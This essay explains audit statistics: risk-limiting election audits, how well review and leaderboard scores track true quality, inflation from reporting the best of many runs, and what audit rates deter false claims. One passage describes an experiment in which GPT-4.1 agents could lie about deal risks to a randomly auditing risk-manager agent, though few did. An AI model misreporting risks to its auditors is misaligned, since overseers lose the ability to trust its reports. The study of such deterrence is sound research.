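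Texas began its first statewide audit of this kind in November 2026. *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep* (Radcliffe, 2026) reports that officials rolled 20 ten-sided dice in public to generate the random selection of ballots, which counties then compared with the reported results. One of the contests was a Senate race with a reported margin of 12 percentage points, or about 1.19 million votes.

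The number of ballots needed depends mostly on the margin. A simple rule from Rivest (2017), in *ClipAudit*, shows why. If a sampled ballots are for the reported winner and b are for the opponent, the audit stops when

a − b ≥ β√(a + b)

where β is a constant that depends on the risk limit and the number of votes cast. If β were 3, a lead of 30 in the first 100 ballots would end the audit, as would a lead of 60 in the first 400. With a true margin m, the expected lead after n ballots is mn, which catches up with β√n when n is about (β/m)². Halving the margin therefore quadruples the number of ballots.

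With a 5% risk limit, a similar method in *Bernoulli Ballot Polling* (2018) needs about 600 ballots on average for a 10-point margin and 2,400 for a 5-point margin. By the same scaling, a 12-point margin would need about 420 ballots, out of roughly 10 million cast in the Texas race. For a 90% chance of finishing with the first sample, officials would need to draw two to four times the average. *Risk-Limiting Tallies* (2019) gives an extremely easy case, in which 90% of ballots are for one candidate and the rest are blank. There, about 19 ballots are enough to identify the winner, even with a risk limit of 0.1%.

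Close contests require much larger samples. *Auditing Australian Senate Ballots* (2016) describes a 2016 contest in Tasmania in which the margin between the last two candidates was about 0.02% of the ballots. Under the scaling above, an audit would need about 150 million ballots, far more than Tasmania's population. The proposed audit instead compares each sampled paper ballot with its electronic record, which would require about 16,000 ballots if there are no errors. It tests only whether those two candidates should swap places, so it doesn't limit the risk of other mistakes. A leaderboard that keeps a record of every graded answer could also reduce its sample by checking individual grades against the evidence instead of estimating each model's score afresh.

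A few hundred Texas ballots can represent 10 million because they are chosen at random. Some Texas critics wanted a hand count of every vote, and the podcaster Joe Oltmann wrote that "A dice roll is not an audit," but the dice only decide which ballots people inspect. If the sample is not convincing, Texas can examine more ballots and ultimately order a full hand recount.

An audit can also stop before it has confirmed every result. *Risk-Limiting Audits for Parliamentary Majorities* (2026) proposes auditing only until it is clear which party controls a parliament. India's lower house has 543 seats, so a majority is 272. If a party reportedly won 300, 28 of those results could be wrong without changing who governs.

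Research funders can face a similar decision, such as whether to close a programme if more than half of its papers are wrong. If the true error rate is 10%, correct papers outnumber wrong ones 90 to 10, and about ten audits would be enough on average to decide. If the true rate is 45%, the margin is only 10 points, and the funder would need about 600 audits in a large pool. Ten audits would be a very poor basis for publishing an error rate, but the funder may only need to know whether the rate is above half.

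### Stopping once the choice is certain

A risk-limiting audit accepts a small chance of confirming the wrong winner. In *Who Should Verify?*, Bui and Mai (2026) study audits that stop only when the remaining checks could not change the decision.

In one setting, a team uses one AI model to answer a batch of questions and others to review its answers. It must choose one procedure for the whole batch, such as keeping the original answers or adopting those of a particular reviewer. To compare procedures, the team pays for answer keys, each giving the verified answer to one question. It can skip questions on which all the procedures agree, because they don't affect the comparison. For the rest, it calculates the largest lead each alternative could still gain over the chosen procedure if every key not yet bought favored that alternative. The team can stop buying keys when no alternative could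 beat the chosen procedure by more than an agreed tolerance.

Bui and Mai tested this on four sets of procedures for 700 multiple-choice questions, with a tolerance of seven correct answers. Opening keys at random took 599 on average. Their targeted method, which opens the keys most likely to rule out a rival, took 223. Most of the reduction came from skipping questions on which all the procedures agreed, since opening only the keys to the other questions, in random order, took 250. On a second batch of 256 numerical reports, where the procedures agreed less often, the targeted method still needed 157 keys.

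These are large shares of the pool compared with a few hundred ballots out of 10 million, because the goal here is certainty. A small random sample can make a wrong choice unlikely, but the team can make it impossible only by opening enough keys to outweigh everything the unopened ones might contain.

How much the team can skip also depends on how it scores the candidates. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (Kuboyama, 2026) applies the same kind of stopping test to classifiers, using a measure that penalises an error more heavily when the classifier was confident. Two classifiers can give identical answers to every question but differ in score because they were confident about different questions. In 96 of 108 comparisons, Kuboyama could show before reading any labels that checking 20% of them would not be enough to choose between the classifiers. Even with hindsight about which labels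 to read, making that choice required more than half of the labels on average.

Checking enough claims to choose between two procedures may also reveal very little about how often either is wrong. Bui and Mai looked at 48 AI-written reports on electricity demand in Singapore, for which a team could publish either the figure quoted in the report or the latest figure from the model's calculations. The two figures differed in only five reports. Bui and Mai rechecked those five and found both figures wrong every time, so the procedures were exactly tied. They then recomputed the other 43 and found that the shared figure was wrong in 35. Each procedure was right in only 8 of the 48 reports. A team that stopped after five checks would have known that the procedures were equally accurate, but not that both were wrong for five-sixths of the reports.

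### Several claims from one paper, and papers missing from the list

Claims in the same paper often share code, data and authors, so one bug can make them all wrong. Checking five claims in each of 50 papers therefore gives a less precise estimate than checking 250 independent claims. The usual adjustment divides the number of claims by 1 + (m − 1)w, where m is the number of claims per paper and w is the correlation between errors within a paper. If w is 0.5, the 250 claims give about as much precision as 83 independent ones. With an error rate of 10%, the margin of error is then 6.4 points instead of 3.7. If w is 1, checking five claims per paper gives no more precision than checking one.

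Benchmark results are clustered in the same way when a model answers several questions about one passage or makes several attempts at one question. In Sarkar and Baichoo's data, when a model picked the best of 64 answers, differences between questions accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in whether it was right. More attempts at the same question therefore give little information about how the model would do on others. Bowyer and colleagues found that the standard adjustment for clustering still produced unreliable confidence intervals in small samples, and they recommend a Bayesian model that represents the clusters directly. Checking one randomly chosen claim per paper, or counting each paper once, is simpler for an audit.

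A larger sample will not correct the error caused by leaving papers off the list. Suppose the venue audits only papers that released their code. If 40 of those 800 papers are wrong and 60 of the other 200 are wrong, the true error rate is 10%, but the audits will give an estimate of about 5%, and more audits will only make the venue more confident in the wrong number. Leaderboards that let developers withdraw poor results have a similar problem. The guarantee of an election audit also depends on a trustworthy paper record of the valid votes, as *RiLACS* (2021) makes clear. The venue should therefore draw its sample from the full list of accepted papers.

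## How the share audited changes how well scores track quality

An error rate describes a whole venue, but most people who use a venue's scores want to compare individual papers. A hiring committee, for instance, wants to know whether the higher-scoring paper is actually better. For such comparisons, the share of papers audited matters more than the number audited.

### The formula for truth-coupling

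You and colleagues start with a paper's true quality, T. In mathematics, T would reflect whether the proof is correct and how new the idea is. In experimental work, it would reflect whether the result is valid and how widely it holds. A reviewer who has not verified the paper sees T + Δ, where Δ (delta) is the proxy error. It includes bad luck, unstable measurements and anything authors gain by polishing what reviewers look at. The model assumes that Δ averages zero across papers and is unrelated to T. If a share q of the judgement rests on verified evidence and the rest on the proxy, the score is:

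S = qT + (1 − q)(T + Δ) = T + (1 − q)Δ

Truth-coupling, ρ (rho), is the correlation between S and T, and it takes three steps to derive:

1. The covariance of S and T is Var(T), because Δ is unrelated to T.
2. The variance of S is Var(T) + (1 − q)²Var(Δ).
3. The correlation is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations. Writing r for the noise-to-signal ratio, Var(Δ)/Var(T), gives:

ρ = (1 + (1 − q)²r)^(−1/2)

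Without audits, ρ is 0.71 when r is 1, meaning that proxy errors vary as much as true quality does, and 0.45 when r is 4. If the venue verifies everything, ρ is 1 however bad the proxy is.

The audit rate in this model comes from verification pressure, the ratio of checking work to capacity, written Λ (lambda):

q = min(1, 1/Λ)

At the venue with 1,000 papers, Λ is 20 and q is 5%. The formula is based on auditing papers in random order until capacity runs out.

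Jessica (2026), in *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is*, relays reports that the journal TMLR used to receive 500 submissions in about 60 days and now receives them in 19. If capacity stayed fixed, this would multiply Λ by about 3.2. If r is 1, ρ would fall from 1 to 0.83 at a journal that could previously verify everything. At the venue with 50 audits, q would fall from 5% to 1.6%, but ρ would only fall from 0.725 to 0.713, because the venue was already verifying so little. A stable ρ is therefore poor evidence that a venue is coping. You and colleagues call ρ a lagging indicator, partly because authors may already have shifted effort from sound work to polish.

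Solving the formula for q gives the audit rate needed to reach a target ρ:

q = 1 − √((1/ρ² − 1)/r)

For a ρ of 0.9 when r is 1, this is 0.52, or 516 audits at the venue.

### What happens when the venue audits whole papers

You et al. describe reviewers who verify a paper with probability q and otherwise rely on the proxy. With q = 5%, the venue verifies 50 papers completely and 950 not at all, which leaves the full proxy error in 95% of the scores. Their formula doesn't match this description because it averages the two outcomes within every score, as if each paper were 5% verified.

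The formula fits a venue that checks part of every paper, as long as that part is representative and Δ is the same throughout the rest. Two other formulas are better suited to an audit of whole papers. They follow from the same assumptions about T and Δ, though they aren't in You and colleagues' paper.

**Raw proxy scores.** Suppose the venue draws its audits by lottery, gives audited papers their true score and leaves the other scores alone. Then S = T + BΔ, where B is 0 for an audited paper and 1 otherwise, so B equals 1 with probability 1 − q. The covariance of S and T is still Var(T). The variance of BΔ is the average of B²Δ², because BΔ averages zero. B² is the same as B, so this is (1 − q)Var(Δ), without the square on 1 − q. Dividing as before gives:

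ρ = (1 + (1 − q)r)^(−1/2)

**Shrunk proxy scores.** The venue can do better by moving the unaudited scores towards the average. If we measure T from its average, the best linear guess at the quality of an unaudited paper is (T + Δ)/(1 + r). The covariance of this guess with T is Var(T)/(1 + r). Its variance is (1 + r)Var(T)/(1 + r)², which is the same. Combining the audited and unaudited papers, the covariance of S and T and the variance of S both equal Var(T) × (q + (1 − q)/(1 + r)). The correlation is therefore:

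ρ = √(q + (1 − q)/(1 + r))

| r | Share audited (q) | You and colleagues' formula | Raw proxy scores | Shrunk proxy scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0% | 0.894 | 0.894 | 0.894 |
| 0.25 | 2% | 0.898 | 0.896 | 0.897 |
| 0.25 | 5% | 0.903 | 0.899 | 0.900 |
| 0.25 | 50% | 0.970 | 0.943 | 0.949 |
| 1 | 0% | 0.707 | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| 1 | 2% | 0.714 | 0.711 | 0.714 |
| 1 | 5% | 0.725 | 0.716 | 0.725 |
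| 1 | 50% | 0.894 | 0.816 | 0.866 |
| 4 | 0% | 0.447 | 0.447 | 0.447 |
| 4 | 2% | 0.454 | 0.451 | 0.465 |
| 4 | 5% | 0.466 | 0.456 | 0.490 |
| 4 | 50% | 0.707 | 0.577 | 0.775 |

If nobody changes their behaviour, auditing 2% or 5% of papers barely improves how well scores track quality. When r is 1, auditing 5% raises ρ from 0.707 to between 0.716 and 0.725, depending on how the venue treats the other papers. Even when r is 4 and the venue shrinks the unaudited scores, ρ rises by only about 0.04.

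High accuracy requires auditing most papers. To reach a ρ of 0.9 when r is 1, the venue would need to audit 77% of papers if it used raw proxy scores and 62% if it shrank them, compared with 52% in You and colleagues' formula. When r is 4, it would need to audit 94% with raw scores and 76% with shrunken ones, and the formula also gives 76%.

Shrinking helps because raw proxy scores are more spread out than true ones, which puts audited papers at a disadvantage. Suppose r is 1, the scores are normally distributed, and the venue gives an award to the top 1% of papers. Audited papers are 5% of the total but would be only about 0.3% of the winners, because an excellent audited paper gets the score it deserves and loses to unaudited papers whose scores are too high by chance. Shrinking the unaudited scores removes most of this disadvantage. When there are no audits, shrinking makes no difference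 because it leaves the order of the papers unchanged.

Two imaginary fields described by You and colleagues show how much the treatment of unaudited papers can matter. In the first, Λ is 2 and r is 5. Their formula gives a ρ of 0.67, while whole-paper audits would give 0.53 with raw scores and 0.76 with shrunk ones. In the second, Λ is 10 and r is 100. Their formula gives a ρ of 0.11, while whole-paper audits would give 0.10 with raw scores and 0.33 with shrunk ones.

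In the formula for raw scores, auditing a share q of papers has the same effect on ρ as reducing the variance of the proxy error by that share. Averaging in a second reviewer whose errors are as large as the first's, but unrelated to them, would halve that variance and so improve the scores as much as auditing 500 of the 1,000 papers. The gain is smaller if the two reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* compares human and AI reviews from ICLR 2026 and finds that AI reviewers agree with one another excessively, so adding more of them may not help much.

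### When the assumptions fail

The model assumes that proxy errors average zero, but authors usually try to push their scores up. If every score is inflated by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change. But an audit by lottery removes the inflation from only a few papers, which then tend to rank too low. If the average inflation is b, the variance of the error term becomes (1 − q)Var(Δ) + q(1 − q)b². If r is 1 and b is twice the standard deviation of true quality, auditing 5% of papers lowers ρ from 0.707 to 0.684, so the venue would rank papers slightly better if it ignored its audits. It can avoid this by estimating the average inflation from the audited papers and subtracting it from the other scores.

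Errors may also be correlated with quality, for example if authors with weak results put the most work into presentation. With r at 1 and a correlation of −0.5 between Δ and T, ρ without audits would be 0.5 instead of 0.707. Auditing 5% of papers would raise it to 0.525, a small gain but larger than when errors are uncorrelated with quality.

The formulas work better for scores on a scale than for verdicts of right or wrong. A reviewer can misjudge a wrong claim only by passing it, so the error in a verdict can't be independent of the truth. For verdicts, the sensitivity and false-alarm rate describe the reviewer's mistakes better than r does.

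### Reporting the best of many attempts

Authors can raise the noise-to-signal ratio by running an experiment many times and reporting the best result. Suppose an author makes K equally good attempts, and each measured score has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation s. On average, the best score will exceed the true value by 0.56s if K is 2, 1.54s if K is 10 and 2.25s if K is 50. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) proves that the average error in the best score is at most s√(2 ln K), even when the attempts differ in true quality, because that error can't be larger than the largest of the K errors. Averaging four runs for each attempt halves s, and so halves the limit.

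However, scores can be inflated without raising r. If everyone reports the best of ten attempts, scores rise by about the same amount for everyone. With normally distributed errors, the best of ten also varies less than a single attempt, so an r of 1 would fall to 0.34. The ranking would improve, even though every score would be too high. Inflation can raise r when authors make different numbers of attempts. If half report a single attempt and half report the best of ten, r rises from 1 to 1.26, because scores partly reflect how many attempts each author made.

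Developers differ a lot in how many model variants they test. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) studies Chatbot Arena, which ranks language models by people's votes between pairs of answers. Developers could test several variants privately and publish only the best score. The paper found 27 private variants from Meta on the main leaderboard between January and March 2025, 10 from Google and one from Reka, a smaller startup. To measure the role of luck, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. The 17-point gap was unremarkable because each score had an uncertainty of about 20 points, but a developer allowed to choose would have published the higher score.

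You et al. are more pessimistic about repeated attempts because they assume heavy-tailed gains, where most changes to a method do almost nothing but a few help enormously. They use a Pareto distribution, in which making ten times as many attempts multiplies the typical best gain by 10^(1/α), or about 2.2 when α is 3. The spread of the best gains grows too, so r rises even if everybody makes the same number of attempts. They add that K may grow exponentially with verification pressure, as competition increases and AI makes each attempt easier. They present this as a stylised possibility and do not estimate α or the growth of K for any real field.

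Experiments suggest that the inflation is often well below the theoretical limit. In *Winning by Peeking*, Zhang and Zhao (2026) investigated their own software, Orcetra, which automatically searches for a good machine-learning model. It had beaten two established rivals on 57% of 513 datasets, but it had tried dozens of models on each test set and reported the best score. Using the formula s√(2 ln K), they calculated that this could have inflated accuracy by up to 1.3 percentage points on average, but they measured only 0.27 points. Orcetra scored all the candidate models on the same test cases, so an easy set of cases raised every score together and gave no candidate an advantage.

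Even this small inflation affected the comparison. On 104 datasets, choosing the model on separate validation data instead of the test set lowered Orcetra's share of wins from 37.5% to 32.7%. Most of its remaining lead came from using more computing time than its rivals.

*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) found a similar pattern across 2,047 datasets. Choosing an algorithm by its test score inflated the resulting AUC, a measure that runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect ranking, by 0.013. The inflation was about the same for any number of algorithms up to 11, because their errors were highly correlated. But when a randomised algorithm was rerun with different seeds, the inflation grew with the number of runs.

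The attempt that scores best out of several is sometimes better in quality too. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) had AI coding agents build predictive models several times and kept the attempt that scored best on the data the agents had used. On separate holdout data, the best of three attempts beat a single attempt by 0.0081 AUC, and the best of ten beat it by 0.0136. The runs differed in quality by about twenty times the noise in the holdout score, so luck contributed little to these gains. An auditor who learns that an author made ten attempts therefore can't assume the result is inflated, and should measure the reported attempt again on new data.

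Rewriting a paper with a language model can also add to the proxy error. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* reports that such rewriting significantly raised scores from AI reviewers, though it changed the style but not the science. Like repeated attempts, rewriting distorts a ranking most when only some authors do it.

### When the real differences shrink

The ratio r also rises if true quality varies less from paper to paper. If the standard deviation of T halves and the proxy error stays the same, r quadruples. If r rose from 1 to 4, ρ without audits would fall from 0.71 to 0.45, even if reviewers were as careful as before and nobody cheated.

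Differences between methods can shrink as a field matures or as scores on a benchmark approach the maximum. If the best method already scores 98%, no new method can improve on it by more than 2 points, and most will improve on it by much less. You et al. suggest tracking the gap between the best score and the maximum as a rough sign of shrinking differences. They warn that benchmarks change over time and that the best score may itself be selectively reported.

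In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether a benchmark's balance of signal and noise affects real decisions. For each benchmark, they defined signal as the gap between the best and worst models' scores, and noise as the variation in a model's score over the last few checkpoints of its training, both relative to the average score. AI developers often train small models on several datasets, then train a large model on the dataset that gave the best benchmark score. The researchers measured how often small models ranked pairs of datasets, drawn from a set of 25, in the same order as larger models did.

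The ratio of signal to noise predicted how reliable a benchmark would be, with a correlation of 0.79, though neither predicted it alone. This ratio isn't 1/r, because it compares a range with a standard deviation and leaves out some kinds of proxy error, but it supports the same idea. A benchmark's usefulness depends on how large its noise is compared with the differences between models, so even a precise benchmark may be useless if the models barely differ. Heineman and colleagues also made the rankings more reliable by averaging scores over several checkpoints and by dropping the noisiest parts of a benchmark, which reduces r without any audits.

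### Estimating r from audited papers

A venue that audits a random sample can use it to estimate r. You and colleagues propose comparing each reported gain, Y, with the gain found by the audit, Y′. The variance of Y′ approximates Var(T), and the variance of Y − Y′ approximates Var(Δ), so:

estimated r = Var(Y − Y′) / Var(Y′)

They acknowledge that this is imperfect, and one reason is that audits have errors of their own. If the audit's error is independent of everything else and has a variance of v × Var(T), it adds v to both the top and the bottom of the ratio:

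estimated r = (r + v) / (1 + v)

Noise in the audit therefore pulls the estimate of r towards 1. If v is 0.5, a true r of 4 will look like 3, and a true r of 0.25 will look like 0.5. A venue will overrate a very poor proxy and underrate a good one.

The covariance of Y and Y′ avoids this problem. Independent errors don't contribute to it, so it estimates Var(T) directly, and the venue can use:

estimated r = Var(Y) / Cov(Y, Y′) − 1

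Suppose the reported gains have a variance of 8, the audited gains have a variance of 3, and their covariance is 2. The differences between reported and audited gains have a variance of 8 + 3 − 2 × 2, or 7. The simple estimate of r is 7/3, or about 2.3, and the covariance estimate is 8/2 − 1, or 3. If the audit errors are independent, the covariance estimate is better.

An auditor who reuses the original test set will break that assumption. If the test questions happened to suit a method, both the reported score and the audited score will be too high. The covariance will then include this shared error, and the venue will underestimate r. Using new test questions reduces the problem. Repeating each audit with several random seeds reduces the audit's own noise, but it can't correct for questions that happened to suit the method. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025)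 re-evaluated models with ten seeds on three mathematics benchmarks and three seeds on three others. Averaging over ten seeds cuts the variance due to seeds to a tenth.

Fifty audits also leave r quite uncertain. If the audits are perfect, T and Δ are normally distributed, and the estimate of r is 1, the 95% interval for r runs from about 0.57 to 1.76, which corresponds to a ρ between 0.60 and 0.80 without audits. Fifty audits are therefore enough to tell a fairly good proxy from a very poor one, but not to detect the 0.01 or 0.02 change in ρ that auditing 5% of papers would bring.

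### Why the top scores are the most inflated

A high score is more likely than an average one to owe something to luck. You and colleagues derive how much for citation counts, and the same mathematics applies to other scores. If T and Δ are normally distributed and we measure scores from their average, the expected true quality of a paper with score S is:

expected T = ρ²S

The multiplier is the slope of the line that best predicts T from S, which is Cov(S, T)/Var(S). The covariance equals Var(T), so the slope is Var(T)/Var(S), which is ρ². The remaining share of the score, 1 − ρ², is expected inflation. If r is 1 and there are no audits, ρ² is 0.5. A paper that scores 2 points above average is then probably about 1 point better than average, with the other point being inflation. A paper that scores 10 points above average is probably about 5 points better, so the expected inflation rises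 to 5 points.

For a single unaudited paper, the multiplier is 1/(1 + r) however many other papers the venue audits.

You and colleagues show that the same rule holds for the highest-scoring paper in a group. Among 1,000 papers with r at 1, the top score would be about 4.6 standard deviations of true quality above average. The paper with that score would be expected to be only about 2.3 above average in quality, while the best paper at the venue would be about 3.2 above, so the top scorer is probably very good but not the best. If the venue chose 50 papers to audit at random, the chance of including the top scorer would be only 1 in 20.

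Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured this effect on real leaderboards, where a model's score depends partly on which tasks are in the benchmark. For example, they studied a version of SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether AI systems can fix problems in real software, with 173 entries and 500 tasks. They drew 268 tasks at random, allowing repeats, ranked all the entries again, and recorded how much higher the new winner scored on those tasks than on all 500. To estimate how much the top score is inflated, they averaged this difference over 5,000 draws and scaled it down because the full benchmark has less noise. The method does not assume that quality is normally distributed, and it accounts for all the entries facing the same tasks.

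The two leaders were tied at 79.2%. The method lowered both scores to 78.3%, so the estimated inflation was 0.9 points. That is close to the typical gain in the top score, which rose 13 times in 2025 by a median of 0.8 points. Seven of those increases were smaller than the estimated inflation. In the redrawn rankings, each leader came first about 30% of the time, and the third-place entry came first 26% of the time. Xu and colleagues put 13 entries in the top group because their plausible ranks overlapped.

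Across 14 benchmarks, the adjustment to the top score ranged from 0.09 points for WildBench (63 models, 988 tasks) to 3.86 points for the instruction-following part of LiveBench (81 models, 50 tasks). For closely matched models, the inflation in the top score is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes about four times as many tasks.

To test the method, Xu and colleagues randomly split each benchmark's tasks in half, ranked the models on one half and scored them again on the other. Before the adjustment, the winner's score was too high by an average of 2.38 points. After it, the average error was 0.73 points. They also simulated leaderboards in which they knew every model's true score. The adjustment reduced the winner's average inflation in these simulations from 1.41 points to 0.21, but the typical error in any one simulation fell only from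 1.97 points to 1.55. Like most such corrections, it removes a general bias better than it finds a particular model's true score.

These estimates cover only the luck of which tasks are in the benchmark. They leave out selective reporting and the possibility that a model saw the answers during training, both of which could inflate the top scores further. An auditor who reran the leading entries on the same 500 tasks would probably get about 79% again and might conclude that nothing was wrong. To find out how much of a leading entry's score is luck, the auditor has to test that entry on new tasks.

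## How often to audit so that honest reporting pays

Auditing 5% of papers hardly improves a venue's scores if authors behave as before. But the prospect of an audit may make authors more careful with every paper, including the 95% that are not audited. Whether it does depends on how often the venue audits, how reliably its audits catch false claims, and what an author stands to lose.

### The deterrence condition

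Suppose an author is considering a false claim. Compared with honest reporting, the author gains G if the claim goes undetected and loses L if the venue detects it. The venue audits the paper with probability q, and an audit catches the false claim with probability d, the auditor's sensitivity. The overall chance of detection is qd, so the expected payoff from lying is:

(1 − qd)G − qdL

Lying stops paying when this is zero or less, which happens when:

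q ≥ G / (d(G + L))

| Loss if detected (L) | Audit rate needed if audits catch every false claim | Audit rate needed if audits catch half |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the gain itself | 100% | Impossible |
| Equal to the gain | 50% | 100% |
| 4 times the gain | 20% | 40% |
| 9 times the gain | 10% | 20% |
| 19 times the gain | 5% | 10% |
| 49 times the gain | 2% | 4% |

If an author who fails an audit loses just the gain, L is zero and only certain detection is enough. The venue with 1,000 papers and 50 audits needs a loss of at least 19 times the gain, or 39 times if its audits catch only half of false claims. With 100,000 papers and the same 50 audits, the loss would have to be almost 2,000 times the gain.

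L depends on what an honest report would have earned. An author who adds two points to a score in a paper that would have been accepted anyway risks losing a publication for a small gain. But if the honest version would have been rejected, rejection leaves the author no worse off, and L is zero. The threat of rejection therefore deters authors from embellishing good papers much more than it deters them from faking results they don't have.

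An author who lies may also save work, for example by skipping a control experiment. If the work saved is worth s, the required audit rate rises to (G + s) / (d(G + L)). With L at 9G and s equal to G, the rate doubles from 10% to 20%. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) gives a similar condition, but with the signs of the two effort terms reversed. Under the paper's own payoff formulas, more audits are needed when honesty takes more work.

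Bańka and Chudziak also tested audits on two AI agents based on GPT-4.1. One played a trader who proposed deals and described their risks, and the other played a risk manager who audited the descriptions with a set probability. Fewer than 1% of approved deals broke the risk limits, even when the audit probability was zero. In another test, the trader gained 2 from a bad deal that went through and lost 1 if an audit exposed it, so lying should have paid unless the chance of detection was at least two-thirds. The audit probability was only 30%, yet just 0.4% of approved deals were bad. Because the trader behaved well even when lying should have paid, these results tell us little about whether audits deter lying, although Bańka and Chudziak see deterrence in them.

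### Authors who submit many papers

At an audit rate of 2%, an author who submits 50 papers has a 64% chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) of being audited at least once. At the venue's rate of 5%, the chance is 40% after 10 papers and 92% after 50.

This exposure doesn't necessarily make lying less attractive. If a failed audit affects only the audited paper, the author takes the same gamble 50 times, and at an audit rate of 2% the loss still has to be 49 times the gain to deter lying.

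Being caught matters more when one failure puts the author's other papers at risk, for example because the venue then audits all of them. Suppose an author fakes all 50 papers, audits catch every fake, and a single failure cancels all 50 gains. The author has a 36% chance of keeping 50G, worth about 18G on average. A further penalty of about 29G when caught, or 57% of the total gain, would reduce that average to zero. Such a rule could deter a laboratory with many papers, but it would do less to deter a student with one paper, who has little else to lose.

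### A model of effort with no penalty

Much of what worries venues is neglect rather than lying. You and colleagues model a researcher who divides one unit of effort between sound work, e, and polishing whatever the proxy rewards, 1 − e. The researcher's payoff is:

f(e) + (1 − q)γ(1 − e)

Here f(e) is the return on sound work, which rises with effort but at a diminishing rate, and γ (gamma) is the return on polish when nobody verifies the paper. The best split is the one where a little more effort would earn the same either way:

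f′(e) = (1 − q)γ

The left side is the return on a little more sound work, which is highest for the first bit of effort. If (1 − q)γ is at least f′(0), polish returns at least as much as that first bit, and the researcher does no sound work. You et al. call this incentive collapse. The condition doesn't depend on how accurate the venue's scores are now, which is one reason they call truth-coupling a lagging indicator.

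For example, suppose f′(e) is 1 − e. If γ is 0.8, the researcher spends 20% of their effort on sound work when there are no audits and 24% when the venue audits 5% of papers. If AI writing tools raise γ to 1.2, sound work stops, and auditing 5% of papers doesn't bring it back, because 0.95 × 1.2 is still more than 1. The venue would have to audit more than a sixth of papers to get any sound work.

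The model has no penalty. An audit stops polish from paying off but costs the researcher nothing more, which is the same as setting L to zero in the deterrence condition. The return on polish therefore stays above zero until the venue audits everything. Suppose instead that an audited researcher also loses P for each unit of effort spent on polish. The payoff becomes:

f(e) + ((1 − q)γ − qP)(1 − e)

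The return on polish now reaches zero when:

q = γ / (γ + P)

This is the deterrence condition again, with γ as the gain, P as the loss, and detection assumed to be perfect. If P is 19 times γ, auditing 5% of papers deters misreporting. A lower audit rate is enough to prevent complete collapse. In the example where γ is 1.2, a penalty equal to γ halves the audit rate at which sound work resumes, from 16.7% to 8.3%.

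You and colleagues conclude that incentive collapse is the default outcome for peer review if claims keep multiplying and verification capacity doesn't grow. Their model no longer implies this if the penalty is large enough. But a venue could reasonably punish an author for running an experiment 20 times and hiding 19 of the results, and hardly for spending a month on the figures and wording instead of on a second dataset. The version of the model without a penalty is more realistic for that kind of neglect.

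### Heavy penalties and false alarms

The table of audit rates seems to favour rare audits with enormous penalties, since they take the least work. The problem is that auditors also fail some correct claims. If the false-alarm rate is a, an honest author can expect to lose qaL, and honesty pays only when:

q(d(G + L) − aL) ≥ G

Suppose the auditor has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. A venue that audits 5% of papers then needs a loss of about 26G to deter false reporting, compared with 24G if there were no false alarms. False alarms barely change the required loss here, although they matter a great deal to honest authors.

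If the penalty deters all cheating and all 1,000 claims are correct, the venue will still audit 50 papers and wrongly fail two or three. Their innocent authors will each lose 26 times what a cheat would have gained (G). If the venue audited 20% of papers instead, a loss of 5.6G would be enough to deter cheating, but about ten innocent authors would suffer it. The total harm to honest authors is similar (64G and 56G), so rare audits with heavy penalties mainly concentrate the harm on fewer people.

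A second, independent audit before any penalty would make wrongful penalties much rarer. If both auditors have a false-alarm rate of 5% and make unrelated mistakes, the chance that both fail a correct claim is 0.25%. The venue would then punish an innocent author about once in eight rounds of 50 audits. The combined sensitivity would fall to 64%, so the loss would have to rise to about 30G.

Even a correct verdict that a claim is wrong doesn't show that the author lied. Some of the venue's 100 wrong claims will be honest mistakes. Penalties severe enough to deter fraud at a 5% audit rate would be very harsh for a coding error, and could discourage authors from attempting difficult work. A venue can reserve its heaviest penalties for cases with evidence of intent, such as altered data, but auditors will find such evidence less often, so d will be lower for those penalties.

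### What economists know about optimal audits

In Robert Townsend's 1979 paper, *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, a starting point for the economic theory, an investor funds a project but must pay to find out how much it earned. If the decision to check follows a fixed rule, the best contract looks like a loan. The borrower makes a fixed repayment, and the investor checks only when the borrower reports earning too little to pay. Checking a borrower who repays in full is wasteful because that borrower has gained nothing by lying. For the same reason, a venue has little need to audit authors who report that their method failed.

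Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik (2020), in *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification*, study an agency that grants a benefit to everyone whose score passes a threshold. The score depends partly on what applicants report about themselves. The agency can audit a limited number of applicants, and those caught lying lose the benefit and pay a fine. Estornell and colleagues prove that the best policy is to audit all suspicious reports with equal probability. A report is suspicious if the applicant might have fallen below the threshold by reporting honestly. Every lie that gets someone over the threshold is worth the same, so if the agency audited some lies less often, applicants would choose those.

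A venue's decision to accept or reject a paper is similar. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 accepted papers would have been accepted whatever their main result was, perhaps because they introduced a valuable dataset. Their authors did not need to lie to get in. If the venue spread its 50 audits over the other 800 papers, it would raise their audit rate from 5% to 6.25%.

Finding the best policy is harder when there are only k places, because each applicant's chances depend on everyone else's reports. But if the benefit is worth 1, the fine is c and there are B audits, honesty is guaranteed when (1 + c)(B/k) is at least 1. This is the deterrence condition with perfect detection, and for 50 audits and 1,000 places it again gives a fine of 19 times the gain. Determining whether any audit policy can make everyone honest is computationally intractable in general, even with two applicants, so a venue may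 have to rely on sufficient conditions like this one.

Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, make the more pessimistic assumption that when an audit policy could lead to several stable outcomes, the worst one for the auditor occurs. In one example, an honest low report earns 1, a high report earns 2, and a false high report loses 4 if audited. A liar can expect 2 − 4q, where q is the audit rate, so honesty earns more if the rate is above 25%. At exactly 25%, people whose honest report would be low are indifferent, and in the worst case they all lie. The auditor's payoff is then 0.25, compared with almost 1.875 when the rate is slightly above 25%. A cautious venue should therefore set its audit rate a little above the threshold in the deterrence condition.

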